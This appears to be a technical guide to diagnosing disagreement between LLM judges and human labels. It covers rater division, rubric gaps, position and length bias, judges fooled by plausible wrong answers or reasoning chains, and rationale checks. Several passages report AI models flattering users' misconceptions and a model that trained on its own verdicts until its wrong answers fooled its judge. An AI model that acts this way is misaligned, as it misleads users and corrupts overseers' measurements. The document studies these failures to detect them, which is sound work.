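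Real divisions are common in preference data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people score each answer. They set aside pairs on which every rater was neutral or had only a slight preference. Raters took opposite sides on 39% of all the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. The most frequent were:

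| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53, and a rater could reasonably prefer either. Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. The researchers identified these causes using their own judgment, and they agreed moderately with one another (kappa of about 0.59).

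A judge's verdict gives little indication of whether the raters were divided. The language-model judge in the same work declared a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where raters were divided and 73.1% of those where they agreed. Training a judge on the full distribution of votes can make it better at recognising divided cases, whereas majority labels don't show which cases were divided.

When the user states a preference, differences in taste among raters no longer explain a mismatch well. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a test built from 1,097 sets of four answers. The answers in each set respond to the same question in different styles, and each answer is paired with a prompt that makes it the right choice. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal answer. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community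 safety workshop, which suits a longer, casual one.

Zhou and Li tested 24 judges. The highest accuracy was 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on choices among all four answers, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the sets, so some of the intended choices may be debatable. Still, given the low scores, a developer should probably look for a stated preference in the prompt before treating a mismatch as a matter of taste.

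### Instructions that leave the question open

Sometimes the instructions omit a rule, so the rater and the judge each have to supply one. Pan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Answer A says that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B gives a single short recommendation. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria: naming two options, mentioning cost, selecting one option, and using at most 12 words. A passes the first two and B passes the last two.

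With weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, B wins by the same margin. The rubric doesn't specify which weighting to use, so a rater who prefers A and a judge that prefers B have both followed it.

Developers can check for this problem without collecting more ratings. They subtract B's score from A's on each criterion, then calculate the weighted total of the differences under every weighting the rubric allows. A wins if the total is always positive, and B wins if it is always negative. In the campus example, the differences are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the total ranges from −0.40 to 0.40, so the rubric does not determine a winner.

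When judges have no rule for resolving conflicting criteria, they often assume one without saying so. Pan and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol 200 pairs with conflicting criteria, each in both orders, and gave it no such rule. It named a winner in 176 of the 400 trials, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption that the verdict required. When instructed to withhold a verdict on conflicts, it named no winners.

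The words in a rubric can be as open to interpretation as the weights. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points to terms such as "objectivity" and "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. A judge has to adopt one interpretation, and its score doesn't show which. Criteria that require evaluation seem especially likely to cause disagreement. *Autorubric* (2026) found a disagreement rate of 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis, compared with 14–15% for enumeration and depth.

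Missing information in an item can also divide raters. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

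That result supports asking clearer questions, but missing context and ambiguous phrasing accounted for only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. Models that used the case text were little or no better than chance at predicting where physicians would disagree. A developer therefore can't find contested cases just by searching for vague wording.

The obvious remedy is a clearer rubric, which requires someone to decide what the rubric should mean. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tried to skip that step by having a language model rewrite the clauses on which five judges disagreed most, without consulting any human labels. On a dataset of news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in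 advance.

Stating a rule for weighing criteria can settle some conflicts between them, though the rule will contradict a small share of raters' overall preferences. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people rate answers on four criteria and choose an overall winner. They allowed each criterion any weight from 0.20 to 0.40. An answer that wins three criteria and loses one must then win overall, because the three weights total at least 0.60 and the fourth is at most 0.40. The rule decided 756 more of the 30,425 comparisons. In these added cases, raters who had an overall preference contradicted the rule 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where one answer won without losing on any criterion.

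Labeling instructions can also be too precise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study in which detailed instructions for coding violence on television produced high agreement among raters. But the instructions also put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification few viewers would accept.

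### Raters who are mistaken or swayed

Raters sometimes choose a wrong answer, and persuasive writing makes this more likely. The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. For each of 266 common misconceptions, a user stated the misconception, one answer corrected it, and another agreed with it. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a judge model scored highest.

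The judge used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored an answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so flattery alone cannot explain their errors.

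*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes two ways such labels arise. A rater may reward an answer for affirming the user, or may share the user's misconception and reward it for matching their own belief. If the second effect is large, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers.

Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than the 2023 study might imply, and often justified. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how strongly answers in three datasets validated the user's claims. They took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating and subtracted the share in which it was less so. The results, in percentage points, were:

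| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

A good answer should agree with a valid factual claim, so the middle row is no cause for concern. The bottom row is more concerning because it covers claims that deserved correction. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, preferred answers were much more likely to validate these claims. In Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries to study diverse values, preferred answers were slightly less likely to do so. This fits the prediction about people who label answers to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

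Checking labels one at a time may miss a bias spread thinly across a dataset. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the chat model OLMo-3-7B abandoned correct answers under pressure 32% of the time after training on preference pairs with no overt examples of sycophancy, up from 12% before. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect pairs had only a weak effect. The pairs came from language models, and a model judge chose the winner in some of them, so they are not evidence of bias in human raters. But a developer who has cleaned a dataset should still test the judge trained on it for sycophancy.

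### Sorting the disputed items

To sort disputed items by cause, the developer needs all the mismatches between judge and label, or a random sample of them. The developer also needs a control sample of matches, because correcting labels only among the mismatches can never lower the judge's measured accuracy. Suppose a judge matches the label on 700 of 1,000 comparisons, and a check of the other 300 finds 60 wrong labels. Correcting those labels raises measured accuracy from 70% to 76%. But if 3 labels in a control sample of 100 matches are also wrong, the judge and the label are probably both wrong on about 21 of the 700 matches, and the corrected accuracy is 73.9%.

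*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a design of this kind to compare a judge called JEV with GPT-6 Astra. From a 990-item subset, it took every judgement that either judge got wrong according to the benchmark, added a control sample, and had a person decide each case without seeing the benchmark's label. The difference between the two judges persisted, and the original labels had if anything understated it. Noisy labels therefore can't be assumed to explain a judge's errors without testing. The paper also used a language model to find items for human review, but on one benchmark that model agreed with the person only 58.0% of the time, so it could not have replaced the human check.

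The next step is blind re-rating. At least three new raters assess each item without seeing the original label, the judge's verdict or its rationale, which might persuade them. Disputed and control items appear in random order, so raters do not know which are disputed. They can answer "tie" or "cannot tell", and they explain their choice in a sentence or two. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) followed much of this procedure on 48 conversations. Three people worked independently, cited evidence, gave a short rationale and could choose "indeterminate". They agreed on 86.1% of final classifications, with an alpha of 0.67.

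The explanations are worth the extra time because they show what each rater cares about. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) predicted individual raters' verdicts from examples of their earlier choices. This beat a model given no information about the rater by up to 9.9 percentage points, and the largest gains came from the raters' own explanations. Adding records of their clicks and reading behaviour often made the predictions worse.

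An expert then checks any item that depends on a fact, a calculation or specialist knowledge, and records the source or working that settles it. More votes from non-experts can't replace this check, because people who share a misconception will confirm the wrong label. For the remaining items, Kraus and Kroll offer a useful scale, which runs from tasks with a single observable answer, such as counting words, to tasks that draw on personal experience and beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. Disagreement about a word count means someone has made a mistake, but disagreement about sexist language is information worth keeping.

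Finally, the developer scores the rubric's criteria separately, checks whether they determine a winner, and records the cause:

| Finding | Recorded cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence contradicts the label, or the rater confirms a slip | Rater | Correct the label and keep the original on file |
| Evidence or a clear rule supports the label | Judge | Keep the label and count a judge error |
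| Raters read a term differently, or criteria conflict with no rule to resolve them | Rubric | Choose a rule and re-rate the affected items |
| Raters understand the task and the facts but still prefer different answers | Real division | Keep every vote and do not count a judge error |
| None of the above is clear | Unresolved | Report these items separately |

A rater can be outvoted without being mistaken. If three new raters prefer the short answer about necklaces and the original rater preferred the long one, the original label still records a real preference. The developer should attribute an error to the rater only when the judgment has a correct answer.

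### Whose judgement the judge should follow

Even after sorting the items, a team must choose whether the judge should match users or informed experts when the two groups want different things. Kraus and Kroll argue for matching users wherever users have to agree with a system's decisions, as in detecting toxic language or choosing the main points of a meeting. Matching users suits a product that depends on their satisfaction, and their votes are relatively cheap to collect.

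But the judge then learns users' mistakes along with their tastes. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested how this can affect best-of-n, using answers from a model instructed to agree with misconceptions. When the Claude 2 judge chose the best of 4,096 answers on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices were still sycophantic. A perfect judge of truth would have cut that to about 25%. Following the typical user also means that a large minority may never get the kind of answer it prefers.

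The other target is informed judgement, meaning what people would choose with enough time, evidence and expertise. Using it protects users from errors they can't detect, such as a faulty statistical analysis behind attractive charts. But expert time is expensive, and experts disagree too, as the physicians did on 22.5% of cases. Users may also like the results less. On DSArena, they often chose the report with better figures over the one the judges considered more correct. On moral questions, the developer also has to decide who counts as informed, which is contested.

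For most products, it makes sense to use informed judgement for facts and safety, and users' preferences for length, tone and format. The developer must still decide how much each should count when they conflict. Cao and colleagues show that developers can then adjust a judge with a fairly small set of labels that reflect that choice. They kept each judge's attribute judgements fixed and learned new weights for them from the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning the judge for all four models they compared, but with the full training data, fine-tuning was better for three of the four. Reweighting can't correct a judge that is wrong about which answer is accurate, because it only changes how much accuracy counts.

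## Disagreement that comes from the judge

When re-rating confirms the human label, the judge has made a mistake. It may have responded to the position, length or format of an answer, or accepted a wrong answer because it looked right. A judge can also give correct verdicts for bad reasons. Agreement figures can't reveal this problem, and it may lead to mistakes on new material. Developers can test for all these problems, mostly by changing the judge's input and checking whether its output changes as it should.

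### Position

To test for position bias, a developer runs the judge twice on every pair of answers, swapping their order the second time. If the judge picks the same position both times, it has chosen a different answer, and its verdict has flipped. The flip rate is the share of pairs with flipped verdicts. Net position bias is the share of all verdicts that favor the answer shown first, minus 0.5.

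Suppose 10 of 100 pairs flip. If the judge picked the first position in all ten, the first-shown answer won 110 of the 200 verdicts, and the net bias is 0.05. If it picked the first position in five and the second in the other five, the net bias is zero, even though the order still decided ten pairs. Both the flip rate and the net bias are therefore worth reporting.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the net bias of 21 judges on MT-Bench, with any built-in reasoning switched off. The size of the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. A bias of 0.192 means the first-shown answer won about 69% or 31% of the time, depending on its direction. The paper also measured flip rates for 16 of the judges and found a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test with objectively correct answers.

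Repeating the test in the same order can't detect position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the comparison, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but it also had the largest position bias.

A judge's bias on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. On the news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), presentation order affected Haiku's verdict in 908 comparisons. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one.

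A stable verdict can still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the JudgeBench answer on 60–69% of stable pairs, so 31–40% of their stable verdicts were wrong. They matched it on 47–51% of flipped pairs, where about half is expected because one of the two orders must give the right answer on each pair.

A judge that changes its choice when the order of the answers is swapped may still have seen a real difference between them. *Tampered ML* (2026) had judges compare sound machine-learning research designs with versions containing a planted flaw. When a judge chose the sound design in only one of the two orders, another model checked the judge's rationale for that correct choice. Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw in 92.0% of these cases and Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%, so most of the correct choices were not lucky guesses. Order seems to have affected whether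 the judge noticed the flaw or how much weight the judge gave it.

### Length and format

Length bias is harder to measure because a longer answer may really be better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that ordinary comparisons can never separate the two explanations. They start from the Bradley–Terry formula and add terms for length and position:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + c(x_A − x_B) + κ)

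A is the answer shown first, θ is an answer's quality, and x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The judge's length bias is c, and its preference for the first position is κ. Suppose κ is zero, A is elaborate, B is terse, and the sum inside the brackets is 1.5. A might be better than B by 1.5 with c at zero, or the answers might be equally good with c at 1.5.

More comparisons do not help estimate c, because lowering c and raising the quality of every elaborate answer by the same amount leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons gave no additional information about c. Removing length bias using comparisons alone therefore requires an assumption, typically that length and quality are unrelated.

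Writing the same content twice, once tersely and once at length, isolates the effect of length. Because the two versions are equal in quality, any preference that remains after allowing for position is due to length. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs with equal content, it always chose the more elaborate version, and it always chose the version with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullets. But it penalised obvious filler, so it was evidently responding to apparent substance rather than word count.

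*Judging the Judges* (2026) compares padded answers with unpadded ones, and complete answers with truncated ones. A judge that selects only for length will prefer the longer answer in both tests, whereas a good judge will prefer it only when it is more complete. Three of the judges favoured padded answers (by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is neutral) but also chose the complete answer over the truncated one 88% to 100% of the time, so they were biased towards length but could still recognise completeness. A Claude model slightly preferred the unpadded answers and chose the complete one 96% of the time.

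Length bias varies widely between judges. Xu and colleagues asked 15 judges to find the five fully correct answers among 30. Five cheap judges found only 50–80% of them, and adjusting for length raised this by 20 to 32 percentage points. Most of the stronger judges found all five without adjustment, although the researchers tested two, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on only one set of answers each.

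Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, including GPT-4o-mini, which always chose the elaborate version in the equal-content test. Both findings can be true because the correlation was measured on natural answers that also differ in quality, and the effect of quality can hide the effect of length. A low correlation therefore does not prove that a judge ignores length.

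Some judges prefer shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested scalar reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. One 8-billion-parameter model chose the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was the concise one, but only 56.2% when it was the verbose one. A smaller model had the opposite bias, choosing the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. A judge can also undervalue presentation. On DSArena, judges chose the report with more figures less often than users did.

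Correcting for length can do harm when length reflects quality. On a dataset of summaries where people gave longer ones higher scores, the correction reduced the share of top summaries the judge found from 0.52 to 0.43. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest applying it only if the corrected verdicts match a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected ones. With ten or more labels, this check never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but even with 40 labels it allowed only 59% of the helpful ones.

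### Information that the verdict leaves out

A judge misled by surface cues may still contain the information needed for a better verdict. In the adversarial pairs of the LLMBar benchmark, the worse answer looks better, often because it is longer. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on these pairs. Their verdicts matched the human label 48.3% of the time in a single order and 45.6% when averaged over both orders. Averaging lowered the figure because position bias had partly hidden the judges' length bias. The median judge scored 89% on the benchmark's easy pairs.

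The researchers then trained a probe for each judge to predict the human label, leaving the judge unchanged. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The probes were right 84.6% of the time.

Much of that success could come from a pattern in the benchmark, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the part of the activations that was predictable from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting. The probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels. The 68.6% is a fairer estimate of what the judges encode about quality, though other surface features may still contribute.

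To identify datasets where surface cues are likely to matter, Mukherjee and Sitaram propose a surface-confound score. A developer trains a classifier that sees only the lengths of the answers on part of a labelled dataset, then measures its accuracy on the rest. A score of 0.5 means that length is no help in predicting the human label, and 1 means that it predicts every label. Six of the eight benchmarks they tested were:

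| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict accuracy, averaged over both orders | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 0.80 | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The score describes the labelled data, not the judge. When it is high, the judge's accuracy on that dataset may depend heavily on its preference for long or short answers. The score also roughly indicates where a probe is worth training. Across the eight benchmarks, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the gain from a simpler version of the probe. The researchers suggest a threshold of about 0.75 but advise rechecking it in new settings. On two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, probes gave no advantage.

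A probe's success doesn't show that the judge used the information the probe found. Activations encode many properties of a text. The probe learns from human labels which ones to combine, but the judge may never have combined them that way.

Researchers have to change a judge's activations and see whether the verdict changes to find out what influences it. When Mukherjee and Sitaram disabled the attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in position bias, the bias fell by 33–54%, compared with about 3% when they disabled random heads. They also removed the judges' length bias by deleting one direction from the activations, but this did not improve agreement with human labels. These experiments show that certain components can affect the verdict, but not that the judge relied on the information about quality that the probe recovered.

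Probes require access to the judge's weights and some human labels, so not every developer can use them. But they were much more effective than simpler fixes. On LLMBar and RewardBench 2, probes trained with 256 labels did 17 percentage points better than a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position.

### Plausible answers and the judge–truth gap

A judge that has no reference answer may accept a wrong answer because it looks right. The size of this problem depends on both the judge and the answers it receives. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, t the judge's true positive rate (the share of correct answers it accepts), and f its false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). The overall share it accepts is:

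p = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Subtracting the true accuracy a gives the judge–truth gap:

p − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t)

The first term is the wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second is the correct answers it rejects. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 19 of them along with 72 of the 80 wrong ones. The measured accuracy is then 91%, which is 71 points above the true accuracy of 20%. This gap is at most 1 − a, so if 90% of the answers were correct, even a judge that accepted everything would be only 10 points too high.

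Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen3 model answer grade-school maths problems, judge its own answers without a reference, and train on its own verdicts. Zhou checked the answers against a key that the model never saw. After two rounds, the model's mistakes had become more convincing to the judge, which accepted 93.8% of answers, up from 71.6%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

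The accuracy was so low because Zhou didn't let the model reason before answering. When the model could reason, its accuracy on a related set of problems was 83.6% and the gap was only 8.6 points. The largest gaps should therefore appear on tasks that are hard for the answering model. The gap can also grow without training, when a judge chooses among many candidates. On programming problems, Zhou had a judge choose from 16 candidate programs. The gap rose from 20 to 59 points, but the chosen programs passed their tests barely more often than a single attempt did.

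### Why similar judges share mistakes

One remedy is to add more judges and accept an answer only if they all accept it. This works well if their mistakes are independent. For example, if two judges each accept half of all wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 25% of wrong answers.

But judges without a reference answer may all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers are plausible, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge still accepts half of the wrong answers overall, but the two now both accept 81% of the plausible ones and 1% of the others, or 41% of all wrong answers. Majority votes and averages have the same weakness, because an answer that convinces every judge will pass under any of these rules.

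In Zhou's experiment, judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, that figure would have been about 47%. Shared mistakes therefore explain only part of the problem, and much of the rest is due to each judge being too lenient. When Zhou trained a model to satisfy all three judges at once, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

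### Committing to an answer first

Zhou found that a much better remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the candidate's. A judge instructed to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if unsure still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. When Zhou required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own solution before making any comparison, that rate fell to 1.2%, even though the candidate's answer remained visible throughout.

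The test used 128 questions, but larger tests support the result. When the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate, the rate was also about 0.01 across all 1,319 test questions. A Llama judge that committed to its own answer first accepted only 3.5% of wrong answers.

The improvement makes sense because a judge that solves each problem independently and requires an exact match can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, so its false positive rate should have been at most about 7%. The actual rate was 71.9%, so the candidate's answer must have been influencing the judge's supposedly independent solution.

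Developers can use the same comparison as a test. They give the judge known wrong answers and measure how many it accepts, then have it solve the same problems without seeing those answers. If it accepts wrong answers more often than it solves the problems incorrectly on its own, seeing those answers is influencing its judgment.

Committing first works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming task, it cut the gap of an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points, but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse, with its gap rising from 59 to 64. The method also needs an answer that the judge can check for a match, such as a number. There is no single correct reply to someone whose presentation went badly. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric for open-ended answers, but leaves this to future work. (Whether judges benefit from reasoning more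 generally is a separate question.)

### Reasoning chains inside the answer

Many language models write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer, and a judge that sees the chain may find a wrong answer more convincing. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess the same answers with and without the chain. The judges gave a yes-or-no verdict without writing reasoning of their own.

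In one test, a small Qwen3 model answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% of them right. The published results give the following acceptance rates for right and wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with chain | Right answers accepted, without → with chain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% → 74% | 94% → 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
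| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 91% → 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |

The reasoning chains made the two weaker judges accept many more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 used the chains to catch mistakes, but they also rejected too many correct answers. With the chain visible, Claude rejected almost half of all correct answers, perhaps because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

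A model was asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was. It named the wrong woman, and in its chain of reasoning it placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a coherent story about her. A judge that doesn't know the answer can assess little except whether the story makes sense.

When the reasoning chains came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept the answers. This was apparently because even the mistaken chains were well written.

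Tu and colleagues also tested the effect of the reasoning chain's fluency by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, such as a statement about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Inserting them at the start of the chain cut Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. The effect was smaller when they came at the end. The final answers were the same in every version, so the differences in acceptance came from how the reasoning read.

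A developer can run the with-and-without test on a few hundred answers whose correctness is known. If the chain makes the judge accept more wrong answers, removing the chain before judging is safer. The developer should also check how many right answers the judge rejects, because overall accuracy can improve even when the judge rejects a large share of them.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

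A judge that chooses the right answer for a bad reason will look accurate until it meets a case where that reason points the other way. Wang and colleagues measure this problem with rationale consistency, the share of a human rater's reasons that the judge also gives. They use a language model to split the rater's explanation into separate points, and the judge lists its own reasons in order of importance, usually up to five. Another model then scores how well each human reason matches one of the judge's, from 0 to 1. No reason can match more than once, so a judge can't earn credit for several points with one vague remark. For each comparison:

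rationale consistency = total score of the best one-to-one matching / number of human reasons

The final figure is the average over all comparisons.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for something called "Tips", with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred answer B because answer A left out the name "Tips", used hashtags unsuitable for an advertisement, and exceeded the limit, though answer B left out the idea of playing in advance.

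Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose B, so both would get full marks for accuracy. The larger model, o3, found that A broke the character limit and omitted the name, and that B omitted the "in advance" idea. It matched three of the four human reasons, for a score of 0.75. The smaller model praised B for its emoji, its clear labels and its heading, which described the advertisements as under 100 characters. It did not check their length, and it scored 0.

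Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", meaning that o3-mini's correct verdicts hid poor reasons. The term usually refers to a model that hides its real goals from its developers, but here it does not imply that o3-mini intended to deceive anyone. Across a larger set of comparisons, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

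Training a judge only on verdicts can make its reasons worse. It reduced the rationale consistency of one Qwen3 judge from 0.25 to 0.21, while training on both verdicts and human reasons raised it to 0.37. After verdict-only training, 62% of the judge's reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18%. Such reasons almost disappeared when the training included human reasons.

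Judges that gave better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. Compared with verdict-only training, training on reasons raised JudgeBench accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter one. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can detect subtle differences despite distracting styles, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points. But much of the gain in rationale consistency did not carry over to other kinds of data. On creative writing labelled by different people, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

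### R-Align and decision certificates

Lai and colleagues' training method, R-Align, makes a single yes-or-no decision about whether a rationale gives the main reasons in the reference. They call a verdict "spuriously correct" if it is right but its rationale doesn't match the reference, as when a judge prefers answer A in the failed-presentation example because it has bullet points.

On HelpSteer3, a dataset of expert preferences, 40.0% of an untrained Qwen3-14B judge's correct verdicts were spuriously correct. Training on verdicts alone increased this to 46.9%, even though accuracy rose slightly. R-Align reduced it to 29.2% and raised accuracy a little further.

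Lai and colleagues also used several judges to train language models and measured the quality of the resulting models. A judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the model it trained, while the share of cases in which both its verdict and its rationale were right correlated at 0.95. The comparison included only a handful of judges, and several were versions of the same model, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the difference is large and also appeared on two other benchmarks.

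Decision certificates do not require a reference rationale. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge's rationale as an argument and scores it on three properties. Soundness measures whether the evidence supports each claim and each inference follows. Coverage measures whether the argument addresses the important differences between the answers, which a separate model lists without seeing the judge's rationale or verdict. Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict under the rubric's weights.

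The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Suppose a judge correctly says that answer A has bullet points, but the judge never mentions empathy. If its rationale scores 0.9 for soundness, 0.1 for coverage and 0.3 for decision support, the overall score is 0.30, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.43. Being accurate about details therefore can't make up for missing the main point.

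Sun and colleagues generate several judgments of the same pair and train the judge to prefer those with the right verdict. When all the verdicts are right, they train it to prefer the best-argued one. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 45.2% to 60.0% for a Llama judge and from 53.6% to 62.9% for a Qwen judge. The training included no swapped pairs, which suggests that some position bias comes from careless comparison. The judges also matched more of the human raters' reasons, even though the training didn't include those reasons.

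R-Align is the more direct choice when a developer has good explanations from the people the judge should follow. Decision certificates suit the many datasets that contain only labels, and they can credit a valid reason that no rater mentioned. But they depend on language models to list the important differences and check the claims. If those models miss the same problem as the judge, the judge can get a high score for an incomplete argument.

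### When a different reason is not a fault

Human explanations are incomplete, so a judge that gives different reasons isn't necessarily wrong. A rater may stop after naming the first few faults, or settle on a preference and then look for reasons to support it. If the judge identifies a factual error that the rater missed, it gets no credit under rationale consistency. With only five reasons allowed, mentioning the error may lower the judge's score by taking the place of a reason that would have matched one of the rater's.

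This makes low scores hard to interpret. The best models Wang and colleagues tested had a rationale consistency of about 0.4. That could be a poor result or a very good one, depending on how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would give independently.

Some of the mismatches between other capable models' rationales and the references may be valid reasons that Gemini 3 Pro would not have given. Gemini wrote the references (in some cases from raters' comments) and also judged whether each rationale matched. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several valid rationales can lead to the same verdict, but they argue that this matters little in practice because the most capable models rarely depart from the references. On HelpSteer3, Gemini's own rate of spurious correctness was 5.6%, the lowest of any model, while other capable models had rates of roughly 12% to 30%.

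When a judge's reason differs from the rater's, a developer should first check whether the judge's reason is true and relevant. If o3-mini had counted the characters correctly, its count would have been a good reason even if the expert had never mentioned the limit. A heading's claim to meet the limit is a bad reason for praise, whether the judge or the rater gives it.

The developer can then edit the answers to test whether the judge's rationale responds to the evidence. Sun and colleagues made small edits that changed an important difference between two answers, then checked whether the judge updated its assessment of that difference. The Llama judge did so in 64.5% of cases before training with decision certificates and in 88.9% afterwards. A rationale that doesn't change after such an edit is faulty, even if it matches the human explanation word for word.

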